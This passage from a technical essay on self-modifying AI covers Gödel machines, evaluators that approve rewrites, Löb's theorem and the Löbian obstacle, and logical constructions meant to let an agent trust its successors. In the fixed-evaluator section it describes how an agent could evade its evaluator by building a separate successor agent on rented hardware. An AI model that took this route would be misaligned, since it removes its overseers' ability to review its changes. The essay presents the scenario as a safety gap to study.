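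A rewrite that keeps the proof searcher and improves it is harder to justify. Schmidhuber's example is making one of the searcher's subroutines twice as fast. Suppose the change cuts each call from 200 cycles to 100 and leaves the output the same for every input. Over a billion calls, the machine saves 100 billion cycles, while making the change takes only a few thousand. Schmidhuber suggested that such a gain may still be easy to prove, because the searcher only has to show which option has the higher utility, without calculating either utility.

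But saved cycles help only if the machine uses them well. The faster searcher will find and carry out further rewrites, and the old one must prove in advance that those rewrites won't leave the machine worse off than waiting would. Fallenstein and Soares (2014) argued in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* that such a machine's target theorem will be very difficult to prove, because the machine would need to trust proofs that its later versions find.

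### What the optimality theorem proves

Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem applies to any formally specified utility function and assumes the axioms are consistent. If the machine runs a switch program because it has proved the target theorem, running that program now has higher utility than waiting for the proof searcher to produce another switch program.

The proof follows from the two values of the switchbit. A value of 0 means that the searcher keeps running, so the utility of leaving the switchbit at 0 already includes any better rewrites the searcher would have found and the time needed to find them. If waiting for a better rewrite were the better choice, the target theorem would be false, and under Schmidhuber's assumption the machine could not have proved it.

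The target theorem is meant to end the regress of evaluators by comparing utility over the machine's whole remaining life. When E considers installing E′, E′ must not only make the agent act well today but also judge later changes well, as must the evaluators it approves, and so on without limit. A rule that accepted any rewrite with higher reward over the next hour could install a fast solver together with a reckless evaluator. Utility over the machine's remaining life depends on all the later judgements, so one proof covers every level, and Schmidhuber describes the levels as "collapsed into one".

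Only E then has to approve E′. Each evaluator approves the next, starting with p(1), which the programmers wrote and no earlier version of the machine checked. The machine's later judgements can be no more reliable than p(1).

The theorem also uses "globally optimal" in a narrow sense, since it compares a rewrite only with what the machine's own searcher would go on to find, not with every possible program. In the lever example, a switch program that took 500 cycles to install instead of 1,000 would earn 50 more units. The machine still runs the slower one because it would lose more than 50 units while looking for the faster one. A machine with a different initial searcher might have found the faster one first.

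The proof is short because the target theorem already contains most of the conclusion, much as the theorem about realistic agents follows closely from the definition of realistic value. The proof must still get from "the axioms prove that switching is better" to "switching is better", which is the inference from □φ to φ. Schmidhuber assumes only that the axioms are consistent, but this inference requires them to be sound, meaning true of the hardware and the environment.

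### False axioms and missing proofs

Suppose the environment axioms imply that every press of the lever yields 1 unit, but the lever actually stops yielding units after a million presses. The machine installs its loop, deleting the only code that might have responded to the lever's failure, and earns 1 million units instead of 98 million.

A machine that still had its proof searcher could in principle change its axioms, but only after proving from the present ones that the change raises utility. Those proofs treat a false axiom as true, so they give the machine no reason to replace it with a correct one. Schmidhuber expected a machine to shorten later proofs by adding theorems it had already derived from its axioms, or by replacing the original axioms with them. These changes would save time but would not correct a false axiom.

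Observation doesn't reliably solve the problem either. The machine can record its inputs as theorems, so it may record that a press gave no reward. Its theory then contains a contradiction, from which every statement follows in standard logic. The searcher could therefore prove the target theorem for any switch program, however harmful.

Schmidhuber pointed out that axioms about probabilities avoid some of these contradictions. If an axiom gives each press an independent 99.9% chance of earning a reward, ten failures in a row have a probability of 1 in 10^30 but don't contradict the axiom. If the axioms allow for several possible environments, the machine can learn which one fits its observations. If the axioms leave out the true environment, the machine can keep preferring bad rewrites without meeting a contradiction. Schmidhuber also thought a probabilistic version might be the most realistic,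 since all physical hardware makes errors.

The machine also keeps a mistaken utility function, as a realistic agent does, because it can replace the function only after proving that the new one is better according to the old one.

The machine also misses useful rewrites whose benefit it cannot prove. By Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, any consistent theory of this kind leaves some true statements unproved, so even a machine with unlimited time must miss some real improvements. A machine with limited time and storage also misses those whose proofs are too long for it. For some combinations of environment and utility function, it can never prove any target theorem, so it keeps its first solver for life and wastes the time it spends searching for proofs.

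Schmidhuber did not think these limits should worry anyone, because if there is no proof that a rewrite is useful, "then humans cannot do much either". Yet programmers regularly adopt changes that they have tested but not proved useful. A Gödel machine can also use test results, and can even prove that an experiment is worth the resources it uses, but before adopting a rewrite it must use the results to prove that the rewrite raises expected utility. Whether it can do this depends on how well its axioms, which the programmers supply at the start, connect evidence with future reward.

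### Attempts to build a Gödel machine

By 2011, Steunebrink and Schmidhuber had built a virtual machine, a program that imitates a computer, to run self-referential code of this kind. Their chapter "Towards an Actual Gödel Machine Implementation" appeared in *Theoretical Foundations of Artificial General Intelligence*, edited by Wang and Goertzel (2012).

In his interview with Muehlhauser, Steunebrink described a system called Sleight. It translates programs from the language Scheme into code for a virtual machine, and the running code can inspect and change its own source, its variables and its record of unfinished function calls. Sleight divides the work into tiny blocks and can interrupt it between any two. On an ordinary desktop computer of the time, this gave a program about 50 million chances per second to examine itself. Several processes can run side by side and alter one another,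 as a Gödel machine's solver and searcher must. A process can cripple itself, but it can't crash the virtual machine it runs on.

Steunebrink considered the technical problem of self-inspection solved, but the complete Gödel machine was still "ongoing work" in October 2013. He was encoding the system's rules of operation in a program that the system itself would run, and he named Löb's theorem as a possible obstacle. He also wanted to find out how well existing theorem provers would handle proofs about running code that contains the prover. He did not report a machine that had proved a rewrite useful and carried it out.

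Steunebrink was also working on a different kind of system, which grows from a small initial program, and he thought people might have to test and correct it as it grows. Later designs that borrow the Gödel machine's name, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine and the Huxley-Gödel Machine, rely on tests. The proofs a Gödel machine requires are nearly impossible to produce in practice, according to The Decoder's *A self-rewriting AI from KAUST revives Jürgen Schmidhuber's vision*.

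### An evaluator that never changes

If the programmers forbid changes to E, no accepted rewrite can lower the standard for later ones. They can examine E once, before the agent starts, and the result stays valid because no new flaw can enter later. But any flaw already in E's method is permanent, so the evaluator with the mistyped limit would keep that limit for as long as the agent ran.

A fixed evaluator also stays slow while the rest of the agent improves. Suppose an agent spends 80 of every 100 seconds on its work and 20 on evaluation. If it makes the code for its work 100 times as fast, the same job takes 0.8 + 20 = 20.8 seconds. The agent as a whole is only 4.8 times as fast and now spends 96% of its time on evaluation.

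Schmidhuber complained that two earlier designs, Leonid Levin's Universal Search and Marcus Hutter's AIXI(t,l), find good programs with a search procedure that can never change. Hutter's design first goes through every proof up to a given length to find programs that correctly predict a lower bound on their own future reward. It then runs all of these programs in every cycle. There can be up to 2^l of them, where l is the maximum program length in bits, so l = 100 allows more than 10^30 programs per cycle. The running time of both designs grows at the best possible rate, but this measure ignores constant factors, which Schmidhuber put at typically far more than 10^1000. A Gödel machine could start with AIXI(t,l) as its solver and replace it once it found something provably better.

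An agent with a fixed evaluator can still be free to change much of the rest of itself. Schmidhuber and his colleagues had earlier built learners that could modify the way they modified themselves, controlled by a "success-story algorithm" that periodically undoes any modification that has not led to faster reward. Suppose a learner earns 200 units in its first 1,000 steps, modifies itself and earns 80 in the next 500. Its rate since the change is 0.16 per step, below its lifetime rate of 280/1,500 = 0.19, so the algorithm reverses the change. These learners solved a complex task in an environment they could only partly observe. However, the algorithm uses only past rewards, so a modification that starts doing harm later can survive for a while.

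Designers could also freeze only the evaluator's proof checker, axioms and target theorem, and let the agent improve everything that searches for proofs. Finding a proof is hard, but checking one is quick and needs little code, so this avoids most of the slowdown. The agent still can't correct a false axiom or move to a standard of evidence other than proof. Fallenstein and Soares studied a similar division, in which a component that the agent does not fully trust suggests an action together with a proof, and the agent acts on the suggestion only if the proof is valid.

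All these protections fail if the agent can get what it wants without changing its own code. Suppose E reviews only edits to the agent's program. The agent rents a server, writes a new agent there with the same goal and a faster evaluator, and transfers its resources to it. E has nothing to review because the agent has not edited its own code. The agent has reason to do this if it expects the new agent to achieve more, even if it doesn't dislike E. Schmidhuber imagined a Gödel machine with a life of 100 years that spends the first 10 building faster hardware. If reward is proportional to computing speed and the machine gets none while it builds, the project increases its total reward if the new hardware is more than 100/90, or about 1.11, times as fast as the old.

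Steunebrink mentioned to Muehlhauser a danger specific to building a separate agent. If the successor is flawed and powerful, the agent that built it may be unable to stop it, whereas an agent that edits itself badly may end up disabled.

To close the gap, E would have to review everything the agent does. A rule against building other agents would not be enough, because E would need to recognize every action that might lead to one, including sending a file to a contractor who will run it. In the model of Fallenstein and Soares, an action covers both what the agent does in the world and the state in which it leaves itself, and later versions of the agent are part of the environment. The evaluator applies one test to both: it requires a proof that the action is at least as good as a default. If the action starts another agent, the proof has to cover what that agent will do, including the changes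 it will approve. So even an evaluator that never changes must decide whether to trust another evaluator's proofs, just as a Gödel machine must when it rewrites its own searcher.

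## Why a proof-based agent cannot trust an equal successor

Suppose a chess program, A, examines 1.5 million positions per second and is considering handing its games to a new program, B, that examines 2.25 trillion. A typical position allows about 35 moves, so in one second A can follow every line of play 4 moves deep (35⁴ is about 1.5 million) and B can follow every line 8 moves deep (35⁸ is about 2.25 trillion). A would need about 17 days to repeat one second of B's calculation and find out what B would play. If A could do this within the game's time limit, it could play those moves itself and would not need B.

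A must therefore judge B without knowing B's moves. More generally, an agent must be able to approve a successor whose particular actions it cannot predict. Researchers call this requirement the Vingean principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. The LessWrong page *Vingean reflection* gives the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its programmers could not foresee its moves, but they knew how it searched through possible continuations, which gave them good reason to believe it would play to win.

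In logic, this kind of knowledge is a general statement, such as "for every move m, if B plays m, then B's search gave m the highest score". A can prove this from B's code without running B. Fallenstein and Soares wrote a separate report on such reasoning. MIRI's *New report* (2015) presents this reasoning as one part of keeping AI aligned with human interests once the AI can improve itself far beyond human intelligence.

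A knows from the general statement how B chooses, but can't conclude that B chooses well, because B's scores could be wrong. If B acts on proofs instead of scores, A can establish that B has a proof for everything it does, but A still needs a reason to believe what B has proved.

### The suggester and the verifier

Fallenstein and Soares built a model in 2014 to study this step. Their agent has a fallback policy, π_fb, which supplies a default action for each observation o. It also has a suggester, a program that tries to improve on the default. The suggester returns an action a together with a proof, in a theory T, of the statement

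EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, π_fb(o))

where EU(o, a) is the expected utility, between 0 and 1, of taking action a after observation o. The agent never has to calculate EU, because a definition of it is enough for proofs.

A verifier checks the proof, and if it is valid, the agent takes action a. If the proof is invalid or the suggester reports an error, the agent takes the default action. Designers could choose "do nothing" as the default, which is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and leave it to the suggester to find something useful. They don't have to trust the suggester, because as long as T is sound, the agent does at least as well as it would by taking the default action, however badly the suggester is written.

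An action in this model can install a new version of the agent, with its own suggester, verifier and fallback policy. Suppose the parcel agent is considering such a rewrite, and its present default action has an expected utility of 0.70. Tomorrow the roads will be clear with probability 0.70 or blocked with probability 0.29. With probability 0.01 the machine will break down, giving a utility of 0. The new fallback policy would give a utility of 0.8 on clear roads and 0.5 on blocked ones, so its expected utility is 0.70 × 0.8 + 0.29 × 0.5 = 0.705, slightly better than the present default.

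But the new version will not always follow its fallback policy. On a clear day, its suggester might offer a proof that a shortcut earns at least 0.8. If that is true, the rewrite is still worth at least 0.705. But if the successor's theory is unsound and the shortcut earns only 0.6, the rewrite is worth only 0.70 × 0.6 + 0.29 × 0.5 = 0.565, and the agent should have refused it.

From the successor's code, the agent can prove that the successor will always either take its fallback action or have a proof that its chosen action is at least as good. The fallback case causes no difficulty. In the other case, the agent has to infer that a statement is true from the fact that it has a proof, which means going from □φ to φ. The programmers made the same inference when they decided to build the agent, relying on their belief that T was sound. The agent has to justify the inference with a proof in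 T.

### A proof of Löb's theorem

By Löb's theorem, if T proves □φ → φ, then T already proves φ. This is surprising because □φ → φ seems like such a weak statement. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) illustrates the theorem with the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unproved conjecture in number theory. If T could prove that the hypothesis is true provided it has a proof in T, then T could prove the hypothesis itself, whether or not it is true.

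The proof of the theorem uses a statement ψ that is equivalent, in T, to "if ψ has a proof, then φ". T can express such a statement in much the same way that a program can print its own text, with the template's code number filling the gap. The proof also relies on three facts about □, the derivability conditions:

- **D1.** If T proves a statement χ, then T proves □χ. A proof is a finite text, and T can confirm by arithmetic that the text follows the rules.
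- **D2.** T proves □(χ → θ) → (□χ → □θ). Somebody who has a proof of "if χ then θ" and a proof of χ can join them and add one line to get a proof of θ.
- **D3.** T proves □χ → □□χ. This is D1 again, but now as a statement that T itself proves.

Now assume that T proves □φ → φ. T can then prove each line of the following table.

| Line | Statement | Why it follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ) | This is how we chose ψ. |
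| 2 | □(ψ → (□ψ → φ)) | T proves the left-to-right half of line 1, so by D1 it proves that this half has a proof. |
| 3 | □ψ → □(□ψ → φ) | By D2, a proof of ψ would give a proof of "□ψ → φ". |
| 4 | □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ) | By D2 again, adding a proof of □ψ would give a proof of φ. |
| 5 | □ψ → □□ψ | By D3, a proof of ψ does give a proof of □ψ. |
| 6 | □ψ → □φ | From lines 4 and 5, a proof of ψ is enough to give a proof of φ. |
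| 7 | □ψ → φ | The assumption □φ → φ turns "φ has a proof" into φ. |
| 8 | ψ | Line 7 is the right-hand side of line 1, so the left-hand side follows. |
| 9 | □ψ | T has just proved ψ, so by D1 it proves □ψ. |
| 10 | φ | Lines 7 and 9 together give φ. |

The first six lines hold for any φ. Only line 7 uses the assumption, and D1, D2 and D3 could not replace it, because none of them lets us infer φ from □φ.

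If φ is 0 = 1, then □φ → φ is equivalent to the claim that T never proves 0 = 1, which means that T is consistent. Levine (2026) points out in *Math for AI safety* that Löb's theorem then becomes Gödel's second incompleteness theorem: a theory that proves its own consistency also proves a contradiction.

The same ten-line proof works for any reading of □ that satisfies the three conditions. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, applied it to logics in which □φ means that an agent knows or believes φ. The most widely used logic of knowledge has □φ → φ as an axiom, because anything known must be true. If its language could also express ψ, the agent would know every statement, including the false ones. Logicians can avoid this by leaving self-referential statements out of the language, but Ahrenbach argued that such a logic cannot describe agents that reason about themselves.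 The theorem therefore causes difficulties beyond arithmetic, although an agent that relies on probabilities instead of proofs needs a separate analysis.

### The Löbian obstacle

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied the theorem to self-modification in their 2013 paper *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. In a simplified version of their argument, an agent has a goal G and takes an action only if it has a proof in T that the action achieves G. It is considering a successor with the same theory and rule. For each action b the successor could take, b → G means "if the successor does b, then G comes about".

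1. The agent reads the successor's code. It proves in T that, for every b, the successor does b only if □(b → G).
2. To approve the successor, the agent has to prove that whatever the successor does will achieve G. So for every b that the successor might do, it needs b → G itself and not merely □(b → G).
3. The agent can't look up the proofs, because the successor hasn't found them yet. By the Vingean principle, it doesn't know which actions the successor will take either. It therefore needs the general rule □(b → G) → (b → G) for every b.
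4. If T proves this rule, then by Löb's theorem T also proves b → G for every b.

Suppose the goal is to deliver the parcels and one possible action is to burn them. T would then prove that burning the parcels delivers them, and the successor's rule would permit it to burn them. In Fallenstein and Soares's model, T would similarly prove that no action is worse than the one the new fallback policy selects.

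If T is sound, it does not prove the rule in step 3, so the agent cannot approve the successor in this way. This problem, called the Löbian obstacle, arises even if the successor is an exact copy of the agent. The agent may therefore be unable to justify a rewrite that its programmers can see is harmless.

Adding the missing rule to T as an axiom does not solve the problem. If the programmers add "T is sound", they get a stronger theory, T′. The new axiom covers proofs in T but not proofs in T′, so an agent that uses T′ still can't approve a successor that uses T′. The programmers could instead use the method that produces ψ to write an axiom saying that the enlarged theory itself is sound, but then, by Löb's theorem, the enlarged theory proves every statement.

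Many other changes do not run into this obstacle. If a rewrite affects only the route planner, the agent can prove directly that the new planner is at least as good, without trusting anyone else's proofs. It can also accept a conclusion from its successor if the successor supplies the proof for checking. Amin recently proposed, in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, that self-modifying programs should attach a proof to each modification so that engineers can prove properties of the whole system. A fixed checker can check such proofs without trusting itself in the sense of step 3. The obstacle returns when the modification is a new checker, because the agent must then approve in advance every proof that the new checker will ever accept.

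### Descending through weaker theories

An agent can still approve a successor that uses a weaker theory. Let T₀ be ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. T₁ adds to T₀, for each statement φ, the axiom "if φ has a proof in T₀, then φ". T₂ adds to T₁ the same kind of axioms about proofs in T₁, and T₃ extends T₂ in the same way. Löb's theorem does not forbid this, because the axioms added at each step are only about proofs in the previous theory. Fallenstein and Soares noted that all these theories are consistent if there is a strongly inaccessible cardinal, a kind of infinite number so large that ZFC cannot prove one exists.

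Suppose the first agent uses T₃.

| Agent | Theory it uses | Strongest theory it can prove sound this way | Successors still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | T₃ | T₂ | 3 |
| Second | T₂ | T₁ | 2 |
| Third | T₁ | T₀ | 1 |
| Fourth | T₀ | none | 0 |

The first agent proves from the second agent's code that it acts only on proofs in T₂. The axioms of T₃ let the first agent infer "b achieves G" from "T₂ proves that b achieves G", so it approves the second agent. It doesn't need to examine the third agent separately, because building the third agent is also an action, and the second agent does it only with a proof in T₂ that doing so achieves G.

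The fourth agent can still deliver parcels, but it cannot use this argument to approve another agent that acts on proofs. In Fallenstein and Soares's example, the first agent uses T₇ and the series ends after seven rewrites.

A designer could start the agent with a much higher-numbered theory, such as number 1 billion. The agent could then approve a billion successors in a row, the number of changes Yudkowsky hoped a guarantee would survive. However, in this model, even staying the same counts as choosing a successor. If the agent had to approve its own continuation once per second, it would use up a billion theories in about 32 years. Starting with an infinite number doesn't help either. An agent using a theory above all of T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on could approve a successor that uses any of them, but the first successor must use a particular one, such as T₅₀₀, and then only 500 steps remain.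 Larger infinite numbers of this kind (the ordinals) have the same problem, because every descending sequence of ordinals is finite.

The agent also loses some ability to prove things at each step. Suppose T₀ were Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. To build a Goodstein sequence, write a number in base 2, with the exponents also in base 2. Replace every 2 with a 3 and subtract 1, then replace every 3 with a 4 and subtract 1, and so on. Starting from 3, the sequence is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. Starting from 4, it takes more than 10^100,000,000 steps, but it also ends at 0.

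Peano arithmetic can prove for each starting number separately that its Goodstein sequence reaches 0. Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that it cannot prove this for all starting numbers at once. T₁ can, because it adds the general rule that whatever Peano arithmetic proves about each number is true. An agent with T₁ could therefore approve a program whose safety depends on such sequences always ending, while its successor with T₀ could not. Goodstein sequences seldom matter in practice, but the loss is awkward for a design meant to improve itself, because as the agents become faster or better at their work, they can approve fewer good rewrites. Later researchers proposed repairs meant to avoid this decline.

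### The obstacle in the Gödel machine

In Fallenstein and Soares's terms, a Gödel machine is a suggester-verifier agent whose fallback policy is to remain a Gödel machine. To accept a rewrite that keeps a proof searcher and the same theory, it must trust the proofs that the new searcher will find, so it faces the Löbian obstacle. It could accept only successors with weaker theories, but then the theory would get weaker with each such rewrite.

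The fallback policy causes a second difficulty, because the target theorem compares switching with waiting. A machine that waits keeps searching for proofs in T, and T cannot prove its own consistency. T therefore cannot rule out that the waiting machine will find a contradiction and use it to "prove" that some arbitrary switch program is worth running, and that program might happen to be the best one possible. Fallenstein and Soares concluded that, for this reason, the machine cannot prove any particular action to be strictly better than waiting.

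This conclusion is too strong for environments where reward lost by waiting cannot be recovered later, even with luck. In the lever example, the upper limit on what the machine could earn by waiting was lower than the return from switching at once, and that limit holds even if the machine accepts a program because of a contradiction. The loop that replaces the machine also contains no proof searcher, so the machine does not have to trust any later proofs.

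A faster proof searcher is a harder case, although Schmidhuber thought its benefit might be easy to prove. If T were inconsistent, the faster searcher would also find harmful rewrites sooner. To prove that speed raises utility, the machine must rule this out or show that the harm would be small. This obstacle does not contradict Schmidhuber's optimality theorem, which applies only once the machine has proved a target theorem. But it is a reason to expect that the machine will rarely prove a target theorem for rewrites that would make it better at improving itself.

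### Limits on the length of proofs

Löb's theorem concerns proofs of any length, but a real successor has limited time and memory. Let □ₖφ mean that φ has a proof of at most k characters. If the successor can't handle proofs longer than that, the agent needs only □ₖφ → φ, not □φ → φ.

For any fixed k, T can prove this weaker statement by checking every text of at most k characters, since there are only finitely many. If one of them is a proof of φ, then T proves φ, and the implication follows. If none is, T proves that □ₖφ is false, which also makes the implication true. But with an alphabet of 100 characters and a limit of 1,000, there are more than 10^2000 texts to check. Shorter methods exist. Pavel Pudlák showed in 1986 that theories such as Peano arithmetic can prove that no contradiction has a proof of at most k characters, using a proof whose length grows only polynomially with k.

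An agent that expects a long series of improvements would prefer a single proof that covers successors of every size. Critch proved a bounded version of Löb's theorem that shows what is wrong with this. Let p(k) be a statement about a number k, and let f(k) be a limit on proof length that grows fast enough. If T proves

for all k, □_f(k) p(k) → p(k)

then there is some number k̂ such that T proves p(k) for every k above k̂.

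How fast f must grow depends on how many characters T needs to confirm that a statement has a proof of n characters. Critch expected this number to be roughly proportional to n in real theorem provers. In that case, f only has to outgrow every multiple of the logarithm of k, which f(k) = k easily does.

Critch used the theorem to study games between programs, but it also applies to successors. Let p(k) be "if the successor whose proofs are limited to k characters burns the parcels, they arrive on time". If T had a general proof that such successors are trustworthy whatever their limit, T would also prove p(k) for every k above k̂. Limiting proof length would then protect only successors with limits of k̂ or less.

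Critch's main example applies the theorem to programs that could actually run. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. A program called FairBotₖ reads its opponent's code and cooperates if it finds a proof, within its length limit, that the opponent will cooperate with it. Otherwise it defects. Two copies of FairBotₖ cooperate with each other once k is large enough. If p(k) means that FairBotₖ cooperates with its copy, the program's code guarantees □ₖp(k) → p(k), and the bounded theorem then gives p(k). One would expect both searches to fail, since each copy seems to need a proof about the other before it can cooperate. Critch reported that all of the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists he asked gave either the wrong answer or an invalid argument for the right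 one.

Self-trust is harmless here because a proof that the programs cooperate causes them to do so. Burning parcels would not deliver them, even if an agent proved that it would.

The remaining case is an agent that writes a separate proof of trust for one successor with a known limit. Critch's reasoning also gives a rough minimum length for this proof. Suppose confirming a proof of n characters takes 10n characters, and the successor's limit is 1,000,000. Let ψ be equivalent to "if ψ has a proof of at most 90,000 characters, then φ". In line 6 of the table, a proof of ψ (90,000 characters) and a confirmation of it (900,000) are combined into a proof of φ. They total 990,000 characters, which leaves 10,000 for joining them within the successor's limit, so line 7 holds. If the proof of trust and the other lines needed to prove ψ take less than 90,000 characters together, line 9 also holds,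 and T proves φ.

So if φ is something T should not prove, the proof of trust must be longer than about 90,000 characters, or 9% of the successor's limit. On these invented figures, an agent limited to proofs of 1,000,000 characters could not approve a successor with a limit above about 11 million. The shortest proof of trust may be much longer than this minimum. If it were twice as long as the successor's limit, the limit would have to halve with each generation, from 1,000,000 characters to 500,000 to 250,000. Each successor would again be weaker than its predecessor, this time because it was limited to shorter proofs rather than because it used a weaker theory.

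A limit on proof length thus makes it possible for an agent to trust an equal successor, provided the agent has the resources this takes in its particular system. Levine lists a closely related open problem: given a proof of □φ → φ with k characters, how long might the shortest proof of φ be? An answer for one standard theory, with explicit constants, would show how much proof length Löb's argument needs. Researchers also have yet to establish, for a specific theory and encoding, a condition of Critch's theorem called internal domination (roughly, that the theory can prove the required facts about growth). As a first step, Levine suggests running bounded proof searches for two simple programs in a weak theory and recording the smallest k at which they cooperate.

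## Logical systems built to restore trust in successors

If each agent can approve only successors with weaker theories, the series ends with an agent that can approve none. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 paper contains two constructions that avoid this limit. One is an endless sequence of theories, each of which proves the next sound. The other is a single theory with an extra constant whose value the axioms leave open. Löb's theorem does not rule them out, because no theory in either construction proves its own soundness outright.

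### An endless sequence of theories

The first agent uses a theory S₀, its successor uses S₁, the next uses S₂ and so on. Each theory contains Peano arithmetic. In the simplest version, Sₙ also has the axiom "if φ has a proof in Sₙ₊₁, then φ" for each statement φ.

This version is inconsistent. The theories differ only in their numbers, so raising every number in an S₀ proof by 1 turns it into an S₁ proof, and S₀ can prove this. From "0 = 1 has a proof in S₀", S₀ can therefore derive "0 = 1 has a proof in S₁", and its axiom then gives 0 = 1. So S₀ proves □φ → φ when φ is 0 = 1, and by Löb's theorem it proves 0 = 1.

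Yudkowsky and Herreshoff avoided this by putting a condition, g(n), in front of each axiom:

g(n) → (□ₙ₊₁φ → φ)

Here □ₙ₊₁φ means that φ has a proof in Sₙ₊₁, and g(n) means that the number n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZF, a standard set theory much stronger than Peano arithmetic. For any particular n, Peano arithmetic can confirm g(n) by decoding n and checking the text. It can't prove that g(n) holds for every n, because that would amount to proving ZF consistent. So S₀ can use its own axioms, but the argument about raising the numbers requires it to show that the conditions in all the later theories hold, which it can't do.

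Suppose the parcel agent uses S₀ and its successor acts only on proofs in S₁. As before, G is the goal and b is any action the successor might take. The approval has four steps:

1. The agent reads the successor's code and proves that it does b only if □₁(b → G).
2. The agent decodes the number 0 and finds no proof of a contradiction in ZF, so g(0) holds.
3. The axioms of S₀ now let the agent infer b → G from □₁(b → G), for every b.
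4. Whatever the successor does will therefore achieve G, and the agent approves it.

The successor can approve an agent that uses S₂ by checking the number 1, and the series never has to stop. Each theory is slightly weaker than the one before, since S₀ proves that S₁ is consistent and S₁ can't prove its own consistency. But none is weaker than Peano arithmetic. Designers who want a higher minimum can start from a stronger theory and put a still stronger one in the condition.

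The sequence is consistent if ZF is. Suppose S₀ proved 0 = 1. The axioms of Peano arithmetic are true of the natural numbers, so one of S₀'s added axioms must be false, which can happen only if g(0) holds and S₁ proves something false. By the same argument, one of S₁'s added axioms must be false, so g(1) holds and S₂ proves something false, and so on. Every g(n) would then hold, which means that ZF is consistent. A theory only slightly stronger than Peano arithmetic can carry out this reasoning. If S₀ contained a proof of 0 = 1, that theory could check the proof and then prove that ZF is consistent. ZF can prove everything this theory proves about numbers, so ZF would prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out.

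The drawback is that S₀ proves a false theorem. If every g(n) held, the argument about raising the numbers would work again and lead to a contradiction. S₀ can prove this, so it proves that some g(n) fails, which means that ZF is inconsistent. An agent with the goal of finding a contradiction in ZF could therefore prove that a search through all possible proofs will succeed, and it would start a search that presumably never ends. *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* (Fallenstein, 2013) described the theories as consistent but unsound.

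### A constant with no known value

The other construction, parametric polymorphism, gives every agent the same theory. T_κ is Peano arithmetic with an extra constant, κ, which stands for some whole number. For each statement φ(κ), whether or not it actually mentions κ, there is an axiom:

if κ > 0, then □φ(κ) → φ(κ − 1)

In this axiom, □ refers to proofs in T_κ itself, so an agent can rely on proofs in its own theory, but κ drops by 1 each time it does. For example, if κ is positive and T_κ proves that no parcel will go missing in the next κ days, the agent can conclude that none will go missing in the next κ − 1 days.

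Suppose the agent takes an action only if T_κ proves that the action keeps all parcels safe for κ days. It is considering whether to spend today building a successor that will follow the same rule starting tomorrow.

1. If κ = 0, there is nothing to prove, because no parcel can go missing in 0 days.
2. If κ > 0, the agent checks directly that no parcel will go missing today while it builds the successor.
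3. From the successor's code, it proves that the successor takes an action only if T_κ proves that the action keeps the parcels safe for κ days.
4. By the axiom, the successor's action will keep them safe for κ − 1 days.
5. Today and the κ − 1 days from tomorrow add up to κ days, so the agent has the proof that its rule requires.

The successor can use the same proof to approve an exact copy of itself, and so can every later agent.

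Unlike S₀, T_κ proves nothing false about ordinary numbers. If κ is 0, the added axioms are true because their condition fails, so everything T_κ proves is true. Now let κ be 1. If T_κ proves φ(κ), the axiom requires φ(0) to be true, and we have just shown that it is. So everything T_κ proves is also true when κ is 1, and by the same reasoning when κ is 2, 3 or any other number. The agent's proof that the parcels are safe for κ days therefore holds for any number of days.

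The agent can't draw this conclusion itself, because the argument is made outside T_κ. It can't even prove that κ > 0. With φ as 0 = 1, the axiom implies that T_κ is consistent if κ > 0, so a proof of κ > 0 would let T_κ prove its own consistency. The construction therefore suits rules such as "safe for κ days", which hold automatically when κ is 0. It is also unclear what κ would correspond to in the world, or what it would mean for an agent to believe the axioms of T_κ.

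### The procrastination paradox

Suppose an agent's only goal is that somebody presses a certain button, on any day. Each day the agent can press the button or leave it to the next day's version of itself. It waits if it can prove that a later version will press the button, and otherwise presses it at once. Let P(n) mean that some version presses the button on day n or later. On day 1 the agent reasons as follows:

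1. Tomorrow's version will either press the button or wait.
2. If it presses the button, P(2) is true.
3. If it waits, it has a proof of P(3). Its proofs are reliable, so P(3) is true, and therefore P(2) is too.
4. P(2) is true either way, so I can wait.

The version on day 2 waits for the same reason, and so does every later version. Nobody presses the button, although each version has proved that somebody will. Fallenstein and Soares found that naive approaches in their model led either to this procrastination paradox or to the Löbian obstacle.

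The endless sequence permits the paradox. The agent on day n uses Sₙ, which proves that Sₙ₊₁ is sound, and step 3 needs nothing more. Changing the condition g(n) would not help. In *The Procrastination Paradox*, Yudkowsky (2013) reported a theorem by Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong that if every theory in an infinite series extends Peano arithmetic and proves the next one sound, then all the theories have only nonstandard models. A model is a structure in which the axioms are true, and a nonstandard one contains extra elements larger than all the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2, .... In the button example, P(2) is false for the ordinary numbers. In a structure where P(2) is true, the day somebody presses the button must be one of the extra elements, so it comes later than any day that will ever arrive.

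A descending series of theories prevents the procrastination paradox. An agent that uses T₃ can leave the button to a successor with T₂, which can leave it to one with T₁, which can leave it to one with T₀. The agent with T₀ has no lower theory to trust in a successor, so it presses the button itself on day 4.

T_κ excludes it too. The agent can rely on its successor's proof only if it can prove that κ > 0. It can't, so it presses the button on day 1. Designers might relax the rule and let the agent wait if it can prove "if κ > 3, a later version will press the button". But κ drops by 1 each time the axiom is used, so later versions need proofs that start with "if κ > 2", "if κ > 1" and "if κ > 0". The version on day 5 would need a proof with no condition, and it presses the button because it can't find one. The rule from the parcel example would be a bad choice here, because agents that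 only have to show that nothing goes wrong for κ days can wait forever if an unpressed button never counts as something going wrong.

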